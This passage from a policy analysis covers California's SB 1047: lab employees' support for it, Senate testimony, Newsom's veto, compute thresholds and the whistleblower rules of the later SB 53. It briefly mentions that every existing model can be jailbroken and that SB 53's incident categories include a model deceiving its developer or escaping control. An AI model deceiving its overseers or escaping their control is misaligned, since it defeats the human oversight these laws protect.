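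The Indian trial supports the case for a broader law. Employees knew about the trial, and at least one of them told a director, but skipping the safety board's review broke no law. It would have been illegal only if companies had a legal duty to follow their own safety plans, like the one in SB 1047 for covered models. The breach likewise supports a duty to report serious security failures to the authorities, although the bill's version of that duty was probably too narrow to have covered it.

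Saunders and Kokotajlo made a good case for protecting employees and for holding companies to their published plans, but a weaker one for the rest of the bill. Their charges do not show that 10^26 operations was the right threshold, that penalties should depend on the cost of training, or that California rather than Congress should regulate AI.

They also did not want to rely on employees alone, because a whistleblower law works only if someone recognises the danger and is willing to risk a career by reporting it. Rules on publication do not require anyone to take that risk. Kokotajlo returned to this in 2025, after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety tests. He pointed out to City AM that the law did not make companies disclose what their models could do.

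## Support from staff across the labs and testimony in the Senate, September 2024

Saunders and Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI unhappy, which made their letter easy to dismiss as a grievance. On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, a much larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

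In their short joint statement, the signatories said they believed the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Without accusing any company of wrongdoing, they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, and they considered SB 1047 a meaningful step forward.

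### Who signed

Axios reported around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. At the end of the month, the bill's sponsors claimed support from "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The phrase is misleading if it refers to this statement, because some of the signatories no longer worked at any of these companies.

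The best-known signatories were Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google; Jan Leike, the former co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, also signed, as did Saunders and Kokotajlo. None of them worked at the time for a company that opposed the bill. Leike had moved to Anthropic, which leaned towards supporting the bill, and Musk had endorsed it.

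Other signatories took more of a risk because they worked for companies opposing the bill. The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, counted 37 of them, about a third of the 113: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest included former employees, staff of companies that did not oppose the bill, and people who signed anonymously, but Tech.co does not give a number for each group.

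It describes the anonymous signatories as additional to the 37. If that is right, the 15 people at OpenAI signed by name, whereas all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in June did so anonymously. OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism from its exit papers before either letter appeared, so that change alone cannot explain why more people were willing to be named.

### What the signatures show

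Fifteen people at OpenAI disagreed with the company strongly enough to sign the statement, a figure best treated as a minimum for support of SB 1047 among its staff. It does not show what most employees thought of the bill. Some may have supported it but feared for their careers, and others may have opposed it or never seen the statement. It is also unclear how many people the organisers approached.

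Far more OpenAI employees had signed the letter backing Altman ten months earlier, but they were siding with their chief executive. Signing in September 2024 meant contradicting the company's public position. A signature from September is therefore better evidence of what the signer believed, and not signing is weaker evidence of disagreement.

A later statement drew about ten times as many signatories. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Opinion in the labs may have shifted since 2024, but signing is also much easier when senior executives have done so. The 2024 signatories were also backing a specific bill that several of their employers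 were fighting, rather than a capability that governments might need later.

A rival *Open Letter* asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and invited readers to sign through an online form. The two sides' signature totals would be weak evidence of whether the bill was good or which side had more support among people who built frontier models.

### How the statement differed from the August letter

Saunders and Kokotajlo had based their argument on events at OpenAI, most of which outsiders could check against documents and news reports. The September signatories instead offered a professional judgement, which is harder to check. But they came from several companies, many of them still worked there, and their judgement did not depend on anyone's account of how OpenAI had behaved.

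The August letter had barely addressed Representative Lofgren's argument that the science of AI safety was too young for the bill. The lab employees' judgement helped answer it, because if people who worked at the companies thought the tests were feasible, the bill's demands could probably be met. OpenAI was already testing its models for biological risks, which supported their view.

A feasible test may still be unreliable. Eight days later, Toner (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that the science of measuring AI risks was "extremely immature" and that experts had no agreed way to assess a model's risks. Toner had been on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. She agreed with Lofgren about the science but drew the opposite conclusion. She thought it made no sense for governments to wait for the science to mature, because companies were building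 and releasing more capable systems despite the uncertainty.

Both views are compatible with SB 1047, which required reasonable care rather than proof that a model was safe. A company could have tested a model carefully, missed a danger and still complied. The signatories' claim about feasibility therefore supports the bill's testing duty, but it does not show how much the tests would have improved safety. It also does not address Kwon's main argument, that the federal government should set the rules.

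### Saunders's testimony

On 17 September Saunders testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Newsom had less than two weeks left to decide on SB 1047, but the hearing was about federal legislation. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, had drafted a framework that would license companies developing high-risk AI and create an independent body to oversee them.

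Besides Saunders and Toner, the witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. All four wanted more regulation, and none represented an AI company at the hearing.

#### The pace of progress

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) said a company could plausibly build artificial general intelligence in as little as three years. Saunders pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own.

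He also said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Under OpenAI's framework, he explained, a high-risk model was one that could start to help novices make such weapons. He did not think the company was ready for models like that. People could still "jailbreak" every existing system, meaning talk it into giving help that its developer had tried to block.

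At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders replied that he saw at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. He added that it would probably take longer, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. His forecast was much more cautious than Kokotajlo's, but he argued that even a 10 percent chance justified preparing.

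Not all the other witnesses shared Saunders's focus. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and she preferred systems built for specific tasks. Harris had worked mainly on bias, deepfakes and harm to children, but he said the researchers he talked to who feared human extinction wanted almost the same policies as he did. Their support for regulation shows that a person could accept much of what Saunders proposed without accepting his forecast.

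#### Testing and release dates

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous abilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He told Blumenthal that the company would tell customers when a product would ship and only then decide how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. He saw a real risk that the company would miss dangerous abilities in future models.

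Toner described the same pattern across the industry and asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she gave two examples that were already public: Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint safety board, and OpenAI's rushed launch of GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it.

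Toner was a director at the time of the Indian trial, but her confidentiality obligations limited what she could say, and her answer mostly repeated press reports. She said there were tens of thousands of users in India, whereas Kokotajlo had said a few thousand and Microsoft had called the trial small.

Toner was also fairer to OpenAI than the August letter had been. Hawley read out Altman's 2023 testimony that the company tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before any release, and asked whether this was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be accurately described that way. She worried about who decided how much testing was enough, and whether the safety team joined a project at the start or a couple of weeks before the deadline. On her account, a company can keep a promise as written and still do too little. Saunders and Kokotajlo had described a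 different problem in August, that of broken procedures.

Mitchell and Harris traced the problem to how technology companies reward their staff. Someone who prevents a harm cannot prove it would have happened, so safety work rarely leads to promotion. Mitchell added that people who do this work are therefore less likely to become leaders who can change a company's priorities. Their evidence came from Google and Facebook, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's problems were unique to it.

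#### Security

In his most serious new allegation, Saunders said that for long periods during his time at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI valued what it called "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed researchers down.

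In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo had relied on a newspaper report of a breach that did not reach the models. In the Senate, Saunders testified under oath about vulnerabilities he had seen himself, which did concern the models. He gave no dates or technical details and did not say that anyone had stolen anything. The senators did not ask whether OpenAI had since fixed the vulnerabilities.

SB 1047's duty to protect models from theft would not have applied to GPT-4, which was too small, but Saunders was worried about later systems. He said that if a foreign government stole an advanced model before its developer knew what it could do, the two countries might end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use it.

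#### What whistleblowers needed

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's exit agreement had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems. He asked for a clear point of contact in government who would understand employees' technical concerns and could act on them. He also asked for legal protection for employees who suspect a serious risk to society, even if they do not suspect that anyone has broken the law.

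The other witnesses explained why existing law gave employees little guidance on reporting concerns. Mitchell had tried to work out when reporting a concern would breach a non-disclosure agreement, and she wanted an agency that employees could call for advice before reporting. Without one, she said, a worker was alone against a rich company's lawyers. Toner pointed out that a potential whistleblower might have to guess whether a safety problem was enough of a financial issue for the SEC to protect them.

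For employees of the largest developers, SB 1047 would have met Saunders's second request. It would have only partly met the first, because neither the attorney general nor the Labor Commissioner specialised in AI.

#### Rules for the companies

Saunders also wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and to share the results. This went further than SB 1047, which required a yearly audit of each company's compliance but let companies run their own safety tests. He favoured rules that were set in advance, so that companies had time to prepare, but took effect only once tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The bill instead used computing power and cost to decide which models it covered. Saunders supported the bill despite these differences.

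He rejected the idea that such rules would hold back innovation. He said a large AI disaster would do much more damage, just as the Chernobyl accident had set back nuclear power. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it does not show that any particular rule would prevent a disaster without unacceptable drawbacks.

OpenAI had no representative on the panel and does not appear to have replied publicly to Saunders's claim about the theft of its models. He had predicted that the company would say it was improving, and told the senators that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

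Harris, who had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, came closest of the witnesses to Kwon's argument for federal rules. He said that licensing, registration and liability rules would be expensive for a state to enforce, and that California had a budget deficit and far smaller agencies than the federal government. SB 1047 avoided some of that expense because it required no licences and made companies pay for their own audits. But Harris also criticised the industry. He told the senators that lobbyists in California had persuaded legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, making well-intentioned bills meaningless, while the chief executives of the major AI companies were publicly calling for regulation.

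## The veto and what it answered

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, twelve days after the Senate hearing and one day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate, but he agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe happened.

The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto but did not. An override takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate had passed the bill with 30 votes, three more than an override needs, but the Assembly had passed it with 48, six too few.

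### Newsom's reasons

#### Size instead of use

Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and computing power, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, quotes two reporters who illustrated the point by explaining that small models sometimes deal with electrical grids or medical records, while large ones may do low-risk work such as customer service.

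Regulating by use makes sense for problems such as discrimination in hiring, where the harm depends on the setting. It is less suited to the critical harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that answers customers' questions. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argues that once a capable model is public, people will use it for whatever it can do. If they can download it, the developer has no control over how they use it.

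Newsom's description of the bill was also misleading. The bill placed its duties on the developer, for the model as a whole, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers would not have had to run safety tests. SB 1047 combined two approaches that Newsom presented as alternatives, regulating by computing power and evaluating a system's "actual risks". It used computing power and cost to determine which developers had to assess their models, and whether they could release those models depended on the risk they found.

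#### Smaller models and false security

Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so. He said a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". In June, the Assembly's privacy committee had expressed a similar doubt about judging danger by size. Developers can also pass some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one by training it on the larger model's output, a technique called distillation.

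Newsom's argument is a good reason to cover more models but a weak reason for a veto, which left large models without the bill's safeguards too. He did not propose a lower threshold, and he gave no evidence that the public would have misunderstood what the bill covered.

Newsom also worried that the bill would curtail innovation, and on 17 September he had warned of its "chilling effect". Extending it to small models would have put new duties on the startups and academics that the cost threshold exempted. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, thought that rules on how AI is used could be worse for these groups. He pointed to an existing Newsom order that required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

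Mowshowitz used share prices to gauge the bill's likely effect on the industry. After Newsom's remarks on 17 September, the odds that he would sign fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket, but technology shares barely moved. They made no major move on the Monday after the veto either. This suggests investors expected little effect on companies such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Share prices are poor evidence about startups, or about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded.

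#### Evidence first

Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he seems to have meant a study of how quickly AI is improving and what dangers are likely to follow. As examples of work based on evidence, he cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance and the studies of threats to critical infrastructure that he had ordered from state agencies in 2023.

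*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a column published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, endorsed this objection. It called the bill's requirements "security theater" aimed at speculative risks with little basis in science. Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to imply it had no basis in evidence.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, as Toner had told the Senate. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the experts Newsom turned to after the veto, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early or leave society exposed if they delay. SB 1047 would have eased this problem by making developers keep test records, publish their safety plans and report incidents. Without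 it, California had to rely largely on what the companies chose to share.

### What Newsom accepted

Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that severe consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". This closely resembles SB 1047, which mainly required developers to have a safety protocol and backed that requirement with penalties. He could, without contradiction, want such rules and think the bill applied them to the wrong models, but he did not explain which developers should have to write a protocol.

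Newsom also rejected Kwon's main argument. He disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence and science. He mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but did not predict that the bill would drive them out. OpenAI wanted the veto, but Newsom's reasons for it were largely ones Kwon had not given.

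*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), released the same day, named three experts who would help the state develop safeguards: Cuéllar, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), their report informed SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto.

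The 2024 release also promoted 17 AI bills that Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days. Many dealt with deepfakes, copies of performers' voices and likenesses, or labels for AI-generated content. One required developers to publish information about their training data. Another required the state's emergency services office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. None required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or protected employees who reported dangers.

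### The former employees' case

Newsom did not mention whistleblowers, OpenAI's conduct or the companies' voluntary commitments. The table compares his message with the main claims in the letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo.

| Claim in the August letter | Newsom's response |
|---|---|
| AI may soon help people cause a catastrophe | Accepts that the state should act before one happens |
| OpenAI broke its safety procedures and pressed leavers to stay silent | Passes over |
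| The public cannot rely on voluntary promises | Does not discuss the promises, but wants enforceable consequences |
| Employees need protection when they warn the state | Passes over |
| California should not wait for Congress | Accepts, if the rules rest on evidence |
| SB 1047 is a good way to hold companies to their safety plans | Disputes |

Newsom's opinion of the whistleblower section is hard to know. A California governor can strike individual items only from spending bills, so he had to accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole. He may have liked the section but considered the rest of the bill too flawed to sign. But none of his objections, which concerned size, use and evidence, was a reason to deny protection to an employee who reports a danger, and he could have invited the legislature to pass that part separately. Broad-Cavanagh's headline about Newsom "rejecting" whistleblower protections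 describes the effect of the veto, not a reason he gave for it.

Newsom's silence on the former employees' charges against OpenAI has no bearing on whether they were right. A reader could believe every charge and still agree with Newsom that computing power was a poor guide to danger. Saunders himself preferred rules tied to a model's tested abilities.

Newsom's objections did not weaken the claim that companies might break promises nobody could enforce. He came close to accepting it when he called for severe penalties, which a state would have little need for if it trusted voluntary promises.

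### Reactions to the veto

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the large labs' commitments admirable but said they were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", a point Newsom had not addressed. He also thought the veto message contradicted itself by finding that the bill went both too far and not far enough. Still, he welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them, and said he would work with the governor's experts the following year.

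OpenAI thanked Newsom for his commitment to keeping California a leader in AI innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). It offered to work with him and state lawmakers on "well-defined areas of public interest such as deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy". Newsom had just written that California might have to regulate catastrophic risks itself, but OpenAI did not include them among its examples, which was consistent with Kwon's view that such risks were a federal matter.

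Others who praised the veto also disagreed with parts of the message. Lofgren repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats, although Newsom had refused to rule out state action. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate instead of big technology companies. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI the next month, pointed out that Newsom had criticised the bill for exempting small models, an exemption meant to spare small companies. Brundage saw little sign of a shared principle among California's Democrats.

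Mowshowitz's long collection of reactions quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, but includes nothing from Saunders or Kokotajlo. Clark called SB 1047 an imperfect but promising first step. He thought a thriving AI industry needed the bill's core, which he described as meaningful safety policies and some way to check that companies followed them. He chose to read Newsom's message as agreement with this.

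Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the debate had made developers more aware that they already had to exercise reasonable care or risk liability. The veto left that duty in place, but someone usually has to suffer harm before suing for negligence, and negligence law did not require companies to publish a protocol in advance.

### Lobbying and other influences

Both sides lobbied Newsom heavily. OpenAI and the eight members of Congress urged him not to sign, and Fortune (2024) reported that Pelosi had too. The lab employees, unions and well-known actors supported the bill. Its sponsors counted more than 4,000 supporters who called the governor's office in September.

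Some supporters of the bill were sure that industry lobbying had caused the veto. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists". Mowshowitz suggested three possible motives: concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Neither produced a document or witness showing that anyone or anything had changed Newsom's mind. Bob Salladay, a spokesman for the governor, said that Newsom rejected the idea that he had to be either a friend or an enemy of the technology industry. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes him as saying that the state could protect the public and encourage innovation at the same time.

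Wiener gave the best reason to doubt Newsom's explanation when he said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be changed. He had already amended it repeatedly for companies and legislators. If Newsom's main concern was that the bill left out dangerous small models, he could have asked for broader coverage. That he didn't suggests something else decided the veto, though it is unclear what. Ball believed that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI in future.

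Public opinion probably did not push Newsom towards a veto. Ball helped the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, write a more neutral poll question about SB 1047. Mowshowitz reports that 62 percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, almost the same margin as in the institute's earlier poll. But most people had thought little about the issue, so Newsom could expect few voters to punish him for a veto.

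### Was computing power the wrong measure?

Newsom's objection to the size threshold looks stronger given later evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Those models, some of which advanced the frontier, would have fallen below SB 1047's original threshold, so their own training would not have made them covered models.

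Many people had assumed that the best models would soon be far above the threshold, because each new generation had generally needed more computing power than the last. But developers also found ways to get better results from the same amount of computing power. Kaplan considers these improvements the main source of recent gains in ability, although he still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

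Anthropic could still have been subject to the law despite the disclosure. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the company's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If either model cost over $100 million to train, Anthropic would have had to write a protocol for it and hire an auditor. The bill's whistleblower section would also have applied to the company's staff.

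Nesov's rough estimates show how a fixed threshold can stop covering dangerous models. He guesses that improvements in 2026 let developers achieve the same result with about a third of the computing power. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then take about 10^26. Another improvement of that size would bring it down to about 3 × 10^25, well below the bill's threshold, although the model would be just as capable and dangerous.

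#### Could the state have fixed the threshold?

The Government Operations Agency could not have changed the bill's threshold for the number of operations until 2027. That would have been too late for models released in 2026, but the agency could have lowered the threshold for later ones.

Lowering the operations threshold might not have been enough, because the agency could not change the $100 million cost floor. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model trained with half as many would cost about $50 million, and the law would not cover it even if the agency halved the threshold. As training became more efficient, the floor, which was meant to protect small companies, would also have exempted models from some of the largest developers.

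This is a defect in the bill, but it supports a better threshold more than it supports the veto. The models below the bill's threshold came from a leading lab and could do many kinds of work, unlike the small, specialised systems Newsom had warned about. His preferred focus on high-risk uses might not have covered them either, since a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a high-risk use. A law could instead have covered all the advanced models of any company above a certain size, which would still have spared startups.

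The problem is more serious for agreements between countries. The LessWrong user backslashN worries that proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters will fail if developers can train dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody yet knows. California would have had an easier task than a treaty inspector because it could identify the leading developers without finding hidden clusters.

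#### Measuring ability directly

A threshold based on what a model can do would come closer to Newsom's request to look at actual risks, but a developer can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. The developer can calculate the planned computing power before training starts, which is when SB 1047's first duties applied. A law could use computing power to decide which developers must prepare and test, then use the test results to decide what further precautions they must take.

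In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and falls as models improve. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and each would commit not to pass a limit until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

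Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures over time, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's, noting that labs rarely share such data. A study of AI's trajectory would need these figures as part of its evidence. The two companies released them voluntarily, more than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lacking that kind of analysis.

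## What later laws took from the bill, 2025 and 2026

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025, within months of the veto. It began with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. He added rules on safety plans and incident reports in July, after the experts Newsom had consulted published their advice.

### The governor's expert report

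Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the project, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025. The report takes no position on any bill, but it addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued that lawmakers could act on forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries, as well as on harm that had already happened. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode, it said, to predict that it would do great damage. The report also described what had changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model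 needed them.

Bommasani and colleagues drew historical lessons from tobacco and oil companies, which knew from their own research that their products were dangerous but told the public that the science was uncertain. The researchers stressed that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but they concluded that a government should check what companies tell it, an approach they called "trust but verify". Saunders and Kokotajlo had reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's record.

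On whistleblowers, the experts cited the Right to Warn letter and agreed with its main legal point, that many existing laws protect only people who report violations of the law. Their example was a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without being illegal. Kokotajlo had described much the same thing in the GPT-4 trial in India. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who report risks in "good faith".

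They did not decide whether a law should cover contractors. Covering contractors could make companies more accountable but would also cost more, because developers might need extra reporting channels. They also set aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, though they called both essential to designing a whistleblower law.

Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, former director Helen Toner, and Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the Right to Warn group, reviewed a draft in March 2025. The list of reviewers does not show what they proposed or whether they agreed with the final version. Kokotajlo and several other former employees also challenged OpenAI's planned restructuring that spring. Fortune reports that they signed an open letter about it and joined a court brief accusing the company of betraying its mission.

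### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom under the heading *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He did not name the bill. He proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it did either of two things:

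- sign a parallel framework such as the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models;
- make a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had an agreement with CAISI, so under Lehane's proposal it would have met California's requirements before the legislature finished writing them.

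His reasons were mostly the ones Kwon had given a year earlier, about federal expertise, inconsistent state rules and competition with China. In a public summary the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year could create a patchwork of rules, but it did not say how many of them concerned frontier models. Wanting to avoid duplicate rules was reasonable, and Bommasani and colleagues had also advised California to harmonise its requirements with those of other governments.

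But the proposal would have given the state very little in return. CAISI is not a regulator, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement with it. CAISI's testing also doesn't protect employees who report dangers. If a company signed the code but didn't follow it, California would still have had to treat the company as compliant and leave any enforcement to European officials.

According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's rules, while SB 53 requires them to publish less detailed plans. In effect, Lehane was asking California to accept a company's promises as proof of compliance, a year after two former OpenAI researchers had warned the state not to rely on such promises.

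Lehane also asked California to spare small developers and avoid a liability regime that might drive them away. SB 53 largely did this, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. It also adopted a narrow version of his main idea by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

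### What SB 53 requires

The legislature passed SB 53 on 13 September 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its $100 million minimum training cost. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The revenue test spares startups the extra duties without exempting a rich company whose training costs have fallen. But a company that trains all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations is not covered, however capable they are.

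A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from its internal use of its models. It must also publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The company has to follow its framework and may not make misleading statements about whether it has done so (Fortune, 2026).

SB 53 gives Saunders and Kokotajlo much of what they wanted, because a company can now break the law by breaking its own safety promises. But the company still decides what to promise. SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether a developer had taken reasonable care, even if it had followed its own protocol. SB 53 has no such standard, so a company with a weak framework may have little trouble complying.

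Large and small frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it results in death, injury or damage to property, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft raised the risk of a critical harm. The law also covers one kind of incident that SB 1047 did not name, in which a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

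The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. SB 1047's main penalty could have been much larger, but it generally required actual harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that never publishes a framework, even if nobody has been hurt.

### The whistleblower rules compared

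SB 53's whistleblower protections are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. They are narrower than SB 1047's in some ways and stronger in others.

#### Who is protected

SB 1047's whistleblower protections would have covered everyone who worked for a covered developer for a wage or salary, along with some contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", which Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

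A researcher who tests whether models can help make biological weapons clearly qualifies. A product engineer who happens to learn that managers skipped the test probably does not, and a contractor who was supposed to run it does not either. The definition does not mention former employees. Saunders and Kokotajlo could each have argued that his job at OpenAI met the definition, but the company could have disputed this, since Saunders studied how models work and Kokotajlo forecast AI progress.

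#### What they can report

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

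SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million. An employee might believe that a model acting alone could shut down a port, causing $700 million of damage but no injuries. That would have been a critical harm under SB 1047, but it falls short of a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger that breaks no law, which was the earlier bill's most important addition to existing law. SB 53 may also avoid one of the earlier bill's drafting flaws. The definition of catastrophic risk that Luskin (2025) quotes in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* refers to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models.

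#### Who can receive a report

SB 1047 expressly banned retaliation only for reports to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This better protects people who raise concerns inside the company first, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did with his memo to OpenAI's board.

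Neither version protects someone who goes to a newspaper or publishes an open letter. Luskin adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which could matter to an employee who wants to testify as Saunders did.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, under rules that closely follow SB 1047's. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require the channel to accept reports about other illegal conduct.

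#### What happens after retaliation

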